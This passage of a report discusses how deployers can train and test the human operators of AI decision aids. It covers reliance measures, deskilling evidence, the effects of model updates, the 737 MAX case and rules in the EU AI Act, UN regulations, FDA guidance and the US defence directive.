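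Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin tested short lessons of this sort in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022). In a randomised experiment, members of the public made decisions with a model's help, on cases both like and unlike its training data. Some received no tutorial. The others received either an interactive or a written tutorial, which covered either machine learning in general or the particular model they would use.

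An interactive tutorial about the particular model helped people who were already good at the task rely on the model less where they could do better themselves. No tutorial changed how much people who were poor at the task relied on it. This suggests that a general course on AI is a poor substitute for a lesson on the specific system and site. It is also a reason to check how well operators do the task without the AI before the system moves to a new environment.

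### Practice with real failures

Suppose the silent trial at a new clinic covered 300 scans and found 30 errors, 18 of them on images from an older scanner. Trainers could show operators several of those 18, mixed with correct results from the same scanner, and ask which outputs they would check. Operators need the answer and the reason for it right after each case. They also need enough varied examples to learn the type of failure, because a single memorable one teaches them to spot only that one.

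Hawley and colleagues argue that adding the surprises of 2003 to the training scenarios is not enough, because the next battlefield will produce others. A surprise that appears in every course also soon becomes a routine drill. Trainers can hold some failures back for later sessions and replace them as new ones come in from the site.

Practice at finding an AI's mistakes can also backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants answered, saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, one before the training and one after.

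In between, 177 participants "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right, and received feedback on both. The other 57 simply judged the eight reviews and received no feedback. He and colleagues expected debugging to help people recognise when the AI was reliable. None of their three hypotheses held up, and the debugging groups changed as follows:

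| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

If people had learned to recognise bad advice, the last figure should have risen. It fell slightly, and they also rejected more good advice. They seem to have become more suspicious of the advice but no better at judging it, and since the AI was better at the task than they were, their accuracy fell. Debugging may not have caused even this, because the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that did no debugging. Tiredness or familiarity could account for some of the drop.

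The choice of examples may have contributed. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging cases but on only a fifth of the others. Participants already underestimated it, guessing that it got about six in ten right, and the debugging cases were unlikely to correct them. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early lowered reliance, although the order of the cases made no significant difference.

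Trainers who teach from collected failures will always show errors more often than they occur. At the clinic, they could tell operators that the examples are 18 of the 30 errors in 300 scans, then finish with a series of cases in which errors are as common as they will be in use. Reviewing failures would be more likely to help where operators trust the system too much, which they did not in this experiment. The deployer has to measure whether a course has made operators better at telling the system's errors from its correct results or only more wary.

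### Rehearsal without the system

Operators who take over from an AI system or overrule its wrong answers need to be able to do the work themselves. The best-known recent evidence that they can lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

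The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the researchers allowed for differences such as patients' age and sex.

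Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload as a possible explanation. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The study was observational and had no comparison centres without the software, so it cannot separate the effect of workload from that of AI. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. Since the software is supposed to raise detection, something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the time available for each. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill.

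Doctors may instead have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a marker appearing when there was something to see. If so, the remedy might be to remind them that the software is off and have them search more slowly, rather than to give them the practice that lost skill calls for.

The Polish doctors also still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. If the decline was real, this unaided practice did not prevent it. Hawley and colleagues offer a possible reason when they distinguish experience from *deliberate practice*, in which an expert watches the trainee and explains what went wrong. A doctor who misses an adenoma during a routine examination usually gets no such correction. Rehearsal without the system should therefore use cases with known answers, such as recorded examinations that a panel has already reviewed.

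Practice without the AI system should use cases from the new site. An operator who could once do the job by hand may never have done it with the new site's patients, scanner or air traffic, and rehearsing on familiar cases could give her a false idea of how well she would cope. A deployer can record her unaided accuracy on the new cases before the system goes live, then test her again every few months with fresh ones. There is no good evidence yet on how often these tests are needed.

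New staff are harder to train, because they may learn the job only with the automation switched on. Software that filters information for an expert can keep a novice from seeing the patterns that built the expert's skill. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether beginners need to start on a less automated version.

### What training cannot fix

Training cannot do much when wrong outputs look just like right ones, and a simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose the system is right with probability *a* and the operator is right with probability *h* when working alone. If she replaces a share *r* of its answers with her own, and has no clue which of them are wrong, her accuracy is

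(1 − *r*)*a* + *rh*

The combined accuracy always lies between the system's accuracy, *a*, and the operator's, *h*. If the system is right 80% of the time and the operator 60%, overruling 30% of the system's answers gives 74%, which is worse than accepting them all. If the system's accuracy drops to 50% at a new site, overruling 30% of its answers gives 53%, which is better than accepting them all but worse than switching the system off. A course that only makes operators more suspicious changes only *r*, the share of answers they overrule, so the combined accuracy can never exceed that of the more accurate of the two working alone.

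If a visible sign let the operator recognise half of the 80% system's errors, and she was still right 60% of the time on those cases, her accuracy would rise to 86%. The sign might be an old scanner's label on the image or a warning during use. If there is no such sign, the deployer has to create one or take the decision away from the operator.

Radar interference created the false missile track that led to the Navy pilot's death. The case shows how hard it can be to agree on whether there was a sign that the track was false. The Army's board of inquiry decided there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch and recommended reprimanding the commander. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. If he is right, better drills in following the display would not have prevented the launch.

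Training cannot give people unlimited attention or time. A crew with one minute to identify a target can rehearse what to check first, but with a longer list of checks they may run out of time before they decide. Operators also cannot prepare for a limit nobody has told them about. Boeing, for example, added flight software to the 737 MAX without properly explaining it to pilots.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This took the decision away from crews who could not reliably make it, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more missiles came, but Hawley thought the order had effectively taken Patriot out of the war.

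## Testing whether operators know the current limits

Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do, although a deployer could collect them quickly and cheaply by giving operators a questionnaire after a move. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that had recorded both people's trust in an automated system and how often they used it or followed its advice. The correlation averaged 0.15, so trust ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

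Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from groups of only six people, so the average is rough. The average also compares different people, and an operator may well rely on a system less when her own trust falls, even if trusting operators don't rely on it much more than wary ones do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If the same holds when reliability falls, operators at a harder site could report a large loss of trust but reduce their use of the system only half as much.

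The deployer has to test the operator and the system together, on cases with known correct answers. For each case, the tester records the system's output and the operator's decision, and asks the operator how accurate she thinks the system is in those conditions.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a deployer needs:

- The *belief gap* is the accuracy that operators think the system has, minus the accuracy it actually has. A tester can ask, "Of the next 100 scans like these, how many will the system get right?" A positive gap means that operators overestimate the system.
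- The *share of wrong outputs accepted* measures over-reliance.
- The *share of right outputs rejected* measures under-reliance.
- *Probe questions* test what the operator knows about the present situation. The tester pauses the task to ask them.

Testers should calculate each measure separately for every condition that matters, such as each site or scanner. They should also look at each operator's results. If half of a group puts the system's accuracy at 100% and the other half at 76%, the average is 88%, which is not what any operator estimated.

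### One group of operators at two sites

Suppose a group of clinicians uses a system that labels scans as diseased or healthy. They make 100 decisions at the old site and 100 at the new one, with these invented results:

| Measure | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| System's outputs that were right | 92 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Accuracy the clinicians believed it had | 90% | 88% |
| Belief gap | −2 points | +18 points |
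| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 of 8 (75%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 5 of 92 (5%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| Final decisions that were right | 89 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The number of wrong outputs that the clinicians accepted rose fourfold, from 6 to 24. Almost all of the increase came from the system, which made nearly four times as many errors while the clinicians treated its output much as before. The share of wrong outputs they accepted therefore changed little, so tracking that share alone would have missed the increase.

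The belief gap may explain this, because the system's accuracy fell by 22 points while the clinicians' estimate of it fell by only 2. Lee and See call this poor resolution. At the old site, the same clinicians would have passed almost any test of whether their trust matched the system's accuracy.

A test this small can't show whether the clinicians had become more or less willing to accept errors, because six acceptances out of eight are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 41% to 93%. Testers would need about 375 scans to see 30 wrong outputs at the old site. They could add errors to the test set instead, but the clinicians might then become warier than in ordinary work.

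### The operator's own answer

A clinician who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. To account for this, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice and then decide whether to change their answer.

Suppose the clinicians at the new site do the same. On the 30 scans that the system gets wrong, their first answer is right 18 times. They keep 6 of those right answers and abandon the other 12 to accept the system's error. They also accept its error on the remaining 12 scans, where they had already made the same mistake by themselves.

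*Relative self-reliance* counts only the cases where wrong advice could have led the operator astray. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the formula, which in words is

right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

For the clinicians, this is 6/18, or 33%. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the operator corrects after right advice. If the clinicians are wrong at first on 22 of the 70 scans that the system gets right, and correct 18 of those answers, their relative AI reliance is 18/22, or 82%. They switch to the system's answer 82% of the time when it would correct them and 67% of the time when it would mislead them, so they are only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

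These figures also help the deployer choose a remedy. The 12 mistakes that the clinicians made by themselves are a reason to provide a second reader or more practice with the new site's scans. The clinicians also abandoned 12 right answers, and they needed a reason to doubt the system in those cases.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Counting accepted errors can be unfair to operators. Suppose a clinician has good reason to think that an output is 95% likely to be right and that she would do worse alone. She should accept it, but one time in 20 it will be wrong, and the tester will record her decision as over-reliance.

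Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose judging reliance by the chances of being right, given what was known at the time. They define a person's *reliance level*, *γ*, as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

At the new site, the clinicians and the system disagree on 40 scans. The clinicians are right on 18 of these and the system is right on 22. The clinicians adopt the system's answer on 30 of the 40, so *γ* is 75%.

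To judge whether that is too high, Guo and colleagues compare it with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose 15 of the 40 scans on which the clinicians and the system disagree are blurred, and the clinicians are right on 12 of them. The other 25 are sharp, and the system is right on 19. If nothing else distinguishes the scans, the ideal decision-maker would use the clinicians' answer on every blurred scan and the system's on every sharp one, which gives a *γ* of 62.5%. The clinicians and the system agree on the remaining 60 scans and are right on 48.

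| How someone settles the 40 disagreements | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always uses the clinicians' first answer | 66 |
| Always uses the system's answer | 70 |
| As the clinicians actually decided | 72 |
| Uses the system's answer 30 times, on the best-chosen scans | 76 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 79 |

The best policy that ignores individual scans is to follow the system every time, which gives 70 right decisions. Combining the two sources perfectly would add 9 more, but the clinicians gained only 2. Of the 7 they missed, 3 came from following the system too often, since even the best choice of 30 scans gives only 76 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*. The other 4 came from following it on the wrong scans, which they call *discrimination loss*. They express each loss as a share of the possible gain, here 33% and 44%.

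Telling the clinicians that the system is only 70% accurate might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, they would need to learn that blurred scans are the problem, perhaps from a warning on each one.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it somewhat too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

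Their second case, an experiment on fake hotel reviews, was poorly suited to testing whether people and an AI do better together. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. A deployer can check for this in a small pilot before testing a whole department.

In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the ideal level of reliance than those who saw it from the start. Clinicians may therefore do better in a test that asks for a first answer than on an ordinary day, when the system's label is already on the screen. The tester can collect first answers in some sessions, use the normal display in others, and compare the final decisions.

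The method requires a choice between two answers, so it does not suit a nurse who adjusts a predicted length of stay. The ideal is also hard to estimate. If every case is unique, a calculation fitted to the test results in effect uses the correct answers to make its choices, which sets the ideal too high. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases, but a hospital with 40 disagreements would have few cases in each group.

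### Language models and planted errors

For numerical advice, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between them. A nurse who first expects a hospital stay of 10 days, sees a prediction of 20 and settles on 16 has given the advice a weight of 0.6.

Neither this measure nor a count of accepted answers fits a language model well, because its output may be several pages of text that are partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who agrees with a model's argument but not with its recommendation. It is unclear whether that user has relied on the model. A model's influence can also build up over a long conversation with no single moment of decision.

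They propose using several measures together. A tester could compare the user's draft with the final text to see how much came from the model, track this through the conversation, and record whether the user opened the sources. The tester could also check whether the user achieved her goal, weeks later if necessary. These measures extend the idea of reliance to work that Guo and colleagues' two-answer method cannot describe, but they are less precise. Judging by results also brings back the problem that a sensible decision can turn out badly.

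One of their suggestions, planting errors in the output, is easy to adapt. For the hypothetical system that summarises discharge letters, a hospital could remove a changed drug dose from 10 of 50 summaries and count how often doctors check the original letter and notice the omission.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used it to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading and paste in whole sections, while those who let fewer through read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some people hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the false information, so a tester should not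 count such questions as checks.

Logs like these could help a deployer notice hasty checking without interrupting anyone. But the participants came from two universities, averaged 22 years old and were told to use the chatbot, so the same patterns might not identify a careless doctor.

An operator may also realise that a model will probably get a calculation wrong without knowing the right answer herself, so the accuracy of her final answers will not show whether she knows the model's limits. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people to predict whether the model will succeed on each case. Teaching people about a model's weaknesses improved these predictions, although the accuracy of their joint answers with the model had shown no benefit. This measure is especially useful where operators can pass a doubtful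 case to a specialist.

### Questions during a pause

A driver or pilot supervises a continuous process and may have no separate outputs to accept or reject. Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, for work of this kind. The tester freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the operator about the situation, and compares the answers with the facts. Asking immediately avoids the gaps and reconstructed memories of a later interview, according to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies that found the pauses were not intrusive.

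To test knowledge of limits, the questions might be:

- What information is the system using now?
- Which of its functions or protections are unavailable?
- What will it do next if you do nothing?
- What change in conditions would make you take over?

On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers would have answered "GPS" to the first question for more than a day after the ship lost the satellite signal. On Air France 447, the second question would have tested whether the co-pilot knew that the aircraft could stall.

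*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* describes six problems with freezing a task to ask questions, and discusses eye movements as an alternative. But people can look at a display without noticing what has changed on it, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did.

A self-rating cannot simply replace questions asked while the task is paused. In one military planning exercise, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues found that such questions gave a different result from self-ratings and interviews (*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*). Military buyers often require a new system to maintain or improve "situational awareness", but Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) note in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that there is no standard way to measure it, so programmes use different methods and sometimes measure it poorly.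 A contract should therefore name the method and the questions.

Deployers cannot pause a real ward or motorway to question operators. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied brain measurements as a substitute, testing each type on fewer than 30 people. For now, deployers can more easily run the probes in a simulator and take the other measures during ordinary work.

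### A test plan

A deployer could put these measures together as follows:

1. Set the pass marks before anyone sees a result.
2. Use the people who will operate the system, including new staff and the night shift.
3. Take most of the cases from ordinary work at the new site, with the system's real outputs.
4. Mix in cases from outside the operating envelope, including some that the envelope monitor misses.
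5. Tell operators that tests will take place over the next few months, but not when, or which cases belong to them.
6. Keep the normal workload, with the usual interruptions, deadlines and other tasks.
7. Use recorded cases or a simulator wherever a mistake could hurt someone. In live work, have a second person check each test decision before it takes effect.
8. Ask for the operators' estimates of accuracy at the end of a session, since the question itself may make them more careful.
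9. Report every measure by condition, and use fresh cases for any retest.

A pass mark based on accepted errors per 100 decisions reflects harm to patients more closely than one based on the share of wrong outputs that operators accept. If operators could accept up to 80% of wrong outputs, the clinicians at both sites would pass, despite the fourfold rise in accepted errors. The deployer also needs to limit how many correct outputs operators reject, or they could pass by rejecting everything.

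If the hospital will tolerate no more than 6 accepted errors per 100 decisions, the rate at the old site, clinicians at the new site would have to catch 24 of the system's 30 errors. They currently catch 6. A better briefing is unlikely to close that gap, so the hospital should restrict the system or have it retrained. Even if clinicians caught all 30 errors in a test, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three.

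### Who took the tests, and for how long

Most of the evidence behind these measures comes from people unlike the operators a deployer has to test. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or online workers, and in about seven the researchers only simulated the AI. Many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. An online worker who loses a few cents for a wrong answer has less reason to check the AI than a doctor treating a patient, but the doctor may have less time to check because other patients are waiting.

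Study sessions are also short. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment took about an hour and a half, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time. A short test can show whether operators understood that morning's briefing, but not whether they will still act on it after three months in which the system has nearly always been right. The deployer therefore has to repeat the test.

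Operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so a failure is more informative than a pass. If clinicians accept 24 of 30 wrong outputs when they expect a test, they are unlikely to do better on a busy afternoon. In a simulator, however, some people may take less care than usual because no patient will come to harm.

The deployer can estimate the size of this effect from existing records. If clinicians normally reject 4% of the system's outputs but reject 10% on comparable cases during the test weeks, the test has made them look more vigilant than they usually are.

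## Keeping the limits current after updates, and who must do it

A test of operators shows how well they know one version of a system. The next update can make that result obsolete, even if the new version is more accurate and nothing else at the site has changed.

### How a better model can make the team worse

Bansal and colleagues, whose players did worse after their AI assistant became more accurate, measure this risk with a *compatibility score*. It is the share of the old version's successes that the new version also gets right:

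C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one on 94. The new version corrects all ten of the old errors but fails on six cases that the old one got right. Compatibility is 84/90, or 93%.

Operators who had learned the old version's limits checked the ten cases where it was weak and accepted its answers in the other 90. If their checks always caught the error, all 100 final decisions were right. With the same habits after the update, they check ten cases that no longer need it and accept six new errors. The update raises the model's correct answers from 90 to 94 but lowers the team's correct decisions from 100 to 94. At the rates in Bansal and colleagues' game (4 cents gained for accepting a right answer, 16 cents lost for accepting a wrong one, and nothing for checking), the team's earnings would fall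 from $3.60 to $2.40.

Another version with 94% accuracy might still get the same 90 cases right and correct four of the ten errors. The team would do no worse on the first day and could later stop checking those four cases. In the game, updates that added no new errors improved players' results.

One overall score can hide where the new errors are. Suppose 30 of the 100 cases are elderly patients, the old version was right on all of them, and the six new errors are all in this group. Compatibility is then 80% for elderly patients and 100% for everyone else. From those two figures, a doctor can see that she should check the results for elderly patients, which she couldn't learn from the overall score of 93%.

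Providers can train a model to be compatible. Ordinary training minimises a loss, *L*, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The loss takes no account of what the old version got right, so Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λD

The *dissonance*, *D*, equals the new model's loss on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. Raising *λ* increases the penalty for new errors. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it more. A provider might reasonably accept six new errors that are easy to catch in exchange for correcting ten dangerous ones, as long as operators are told about the six.

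Language model updates have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that after some updates, the new version did worse than the old one in more than 60% of cases, called "negative flips". The count was high for summaries partly because even a small drop in a summary's score counted as a flip. Flips were more common when the overall gain was small, so a slight improvement described in a release note is a reason for more testing.

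A deployer cannot rely on a model's behavior as it answers to identify the cases an update has made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested such signals and, as its title indicates, found none that worked everywhere. The dependable method is to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers.

Operators may not notice a bad update on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. That is useful if the update fixed the fault, but it could also restore trust in a system that still has the fault.

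In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes a further difficulty he calls *update opacity*. Even an expert may be unable to explain why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. A doctor might receive different diagnoses for two patients who are alike in every relevant way, one assessed before an update and the other after. She can't tell whether the system has improved, and may trust the second answer only because it is newer. The same conflict can arise between two hospitals that each retrain their copy of the system on local data.

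One objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without telling their colleagues. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that a software change can affect far more decisions at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a similar problem with conventional software. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, and this changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

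Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when sensors measured both a high g-force and a steep angle between the wings and the airflow. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. After these changes, one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off.

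The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model without simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived Federal Aviation Administration officials about MCAS's expanded scope. Those officials decided what training pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in 2022.

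On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. They listed several faults in their written report but did not mention cutting the power. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft and fought its repeated nose-down movements until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

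Boeing then reminded airlines of the procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, and a few days later told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The pilots had received the warning that the first crew lacked, and the NTSB later complained that the Ethiopian accident report paid too little attention to their performance.

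Information alone was therefore not enough, and Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. Boeing had known since 2017 that an alert for sensor disagreement did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in a 2020 update and did not tell airlines about the problem until after the first crash.

### From provider to deployer to operator

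An update notice has to pass through several hands, and each party knows something that the others don't:

| Who | What they need to find out | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which old successes the new version loses, and which limits, thresholds or alerts have changed | A notice to every deployer before installation, and any serious finding from one site to all the others |
| Deployer | Whether the new version has the same weaknesses on local cases | A short instruction to operators, and reports of incidents and drift to the provider |
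| Operator | Which outputs seem wrong in daily work | The case, the version and what happened, to a named person who replies |

Hatherley discusses "update cards" that would list a new version's accuracy, limitations and biases, along with any changes in which people its training data represent. He notes that developers often don't revise their documentation at all. Even a good card gives operators more to read and doesn't show why the system gave a particular answer. A provider that updates its system every other day could hardly keep up with writing the cards.

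Separate notices for the deployer and the operator would give operators less to read. The deployer needs the full comparison, including compatibility for each important group. The operator mainly needs to know what to do differently, for example: "From 3 March, the readmission score misses more patients over 75. Review these patients yourself before discharge."

Before installing an update, the deployer can run both versions on stored local cases with known answers. If the new version correctly answers all 300 cases that the old one did, but only 30 of them involve elderly patients, it could still, in the long run, get wrong almost 10% of the elderly cases that the old version would get right. The deployer should therefore store enough cases from each patient group and replace them as its patients change.

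After installation, a named person at the deployer should follow the drift tests and incident reports, because each clinician sees too few cases to notice a pattern. A single site may see too few as well. If a fault affects one case in 2,000, a clinic that handles 500 cases a year will see it about once every four years and may dismiss it as a fluke. If 40 such clinics report the fault to the same provider, the provider will receive about ten reports a year.

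A fault report from one site can mislead other sites that run a different version. Hospitals tuned the second Epic sepsis model on their own patients, so a fault at one might not occur at another. Each report should state the version, the local settings and the alert threshold. The provider can then warn the sites that probably have the same fault, and each can check its own stored cases.

The deployer must decide in advance who may suspend the system. An operator should be able to reject any single output, and someone on every shift should be able to stop all use without waiting for the provider. The hospital in the earlier test plan could treat more than six accepted errors per 100 decisions as a reason to suspend the system. The system should restart only when there is evidence that the fault is gone, and staff need a way to work in the meantime.

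Going back to the previous version is often the quickest remedy, but it is another change for operators to learn. Frequent updates can also leave operators behind. If clinicians need four weeks to learn a version's errors and a new version arrives every two weeks, their mental model will always be outdated. The deployer can ask the provider to combine minor updates and send only urgent corrections immediately.

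Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want regulators to require stated limits that include the model version, and evidence linking the tests to those limits. If the evidence fails, the organisation using the system would have to narrow its use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions already made. It is easy to forget to reconsider past decisions. For example, a hospital that learns its new model has been missing elderly patients for a month should review those patients as well as warn its staff.

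### EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has specific duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and systems used in hiring. Three of its articles bear directly on what operators know:

- **Article 13** requires the provider to give deployers clear instructions for use. They must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the original assessment, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates.
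- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system safely.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with, in the words of Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the deployer has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

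The provider has the first two duties because Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes providers responsible for meeting the Act's technical requirements.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

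The same regulation weakened a broader duty on training. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 more specifically requires competent and trained overseers, but only for high-risk systems.

Many older systems will be exempt from the new duties. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore install a diagnostic system in 2029 that the provider first sold in 2027, and neither would have to meet these requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The recital explaining the rule does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Providers therefore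 have a reason to describe an update as minor at the time when deployers most need to know what it changed.

The three articles also do not require a provider to list the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A provider could report that accuracy rose from 90% to 94% without giving the compatibility score. The articles do not set a minimum for how much operators must know, or require anyone to test operators.

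The Act leaves most AI in cars, aircraft, ships and trains to the rules of those sectors, and excludes military systems.

### Driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must define the system's boundaries, and the system must tell the driver when it detects that it has crossed one. It must also monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Manufacturers must explain the limits to users, may not describe the system in a way that misleads them about what it can do, and must report safety-critical incidents to the approval authority.

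A separate rule, UN Regulation 156, requires the manufacturer to tell the vehicle's user about any changes to the vehicle's functions before an over-the-air software update. But an updated model can fail in cases it used to handle even if its official functions have not changed, and the driver may dismiss the message without reading it.

The main gap in Regulation 171 is that a duty to warn when the system detects a boundary does not help when the system cannot detect it. NHTSA's findings on fog and glare concern this kind of failure. The regulation also does not require drivers to show that they know the system's limits. It does not apply in the United States, which is not a party to the UN agreement behind it, so it would not have governed the Tesla software in those crashes.

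### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, it has been able to ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

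The law lets the FDA require labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends telling users that the device has such a plan, and updating the labelling after each change to describe the change and the device's current performance. The guidance is not binding, and it does not ensure that hospitals pass this information on to the staff who use the device.

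Findings made at one site may also never reach anyone else. US hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. They generally don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so a hospital that noticed a drop in a model's accuracy before anyone was harmed could keep the finding to itself. US law also excludes some decision-support software from the device rules if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

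### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Changes to the system, including those resulting from machine learning, require new testing.

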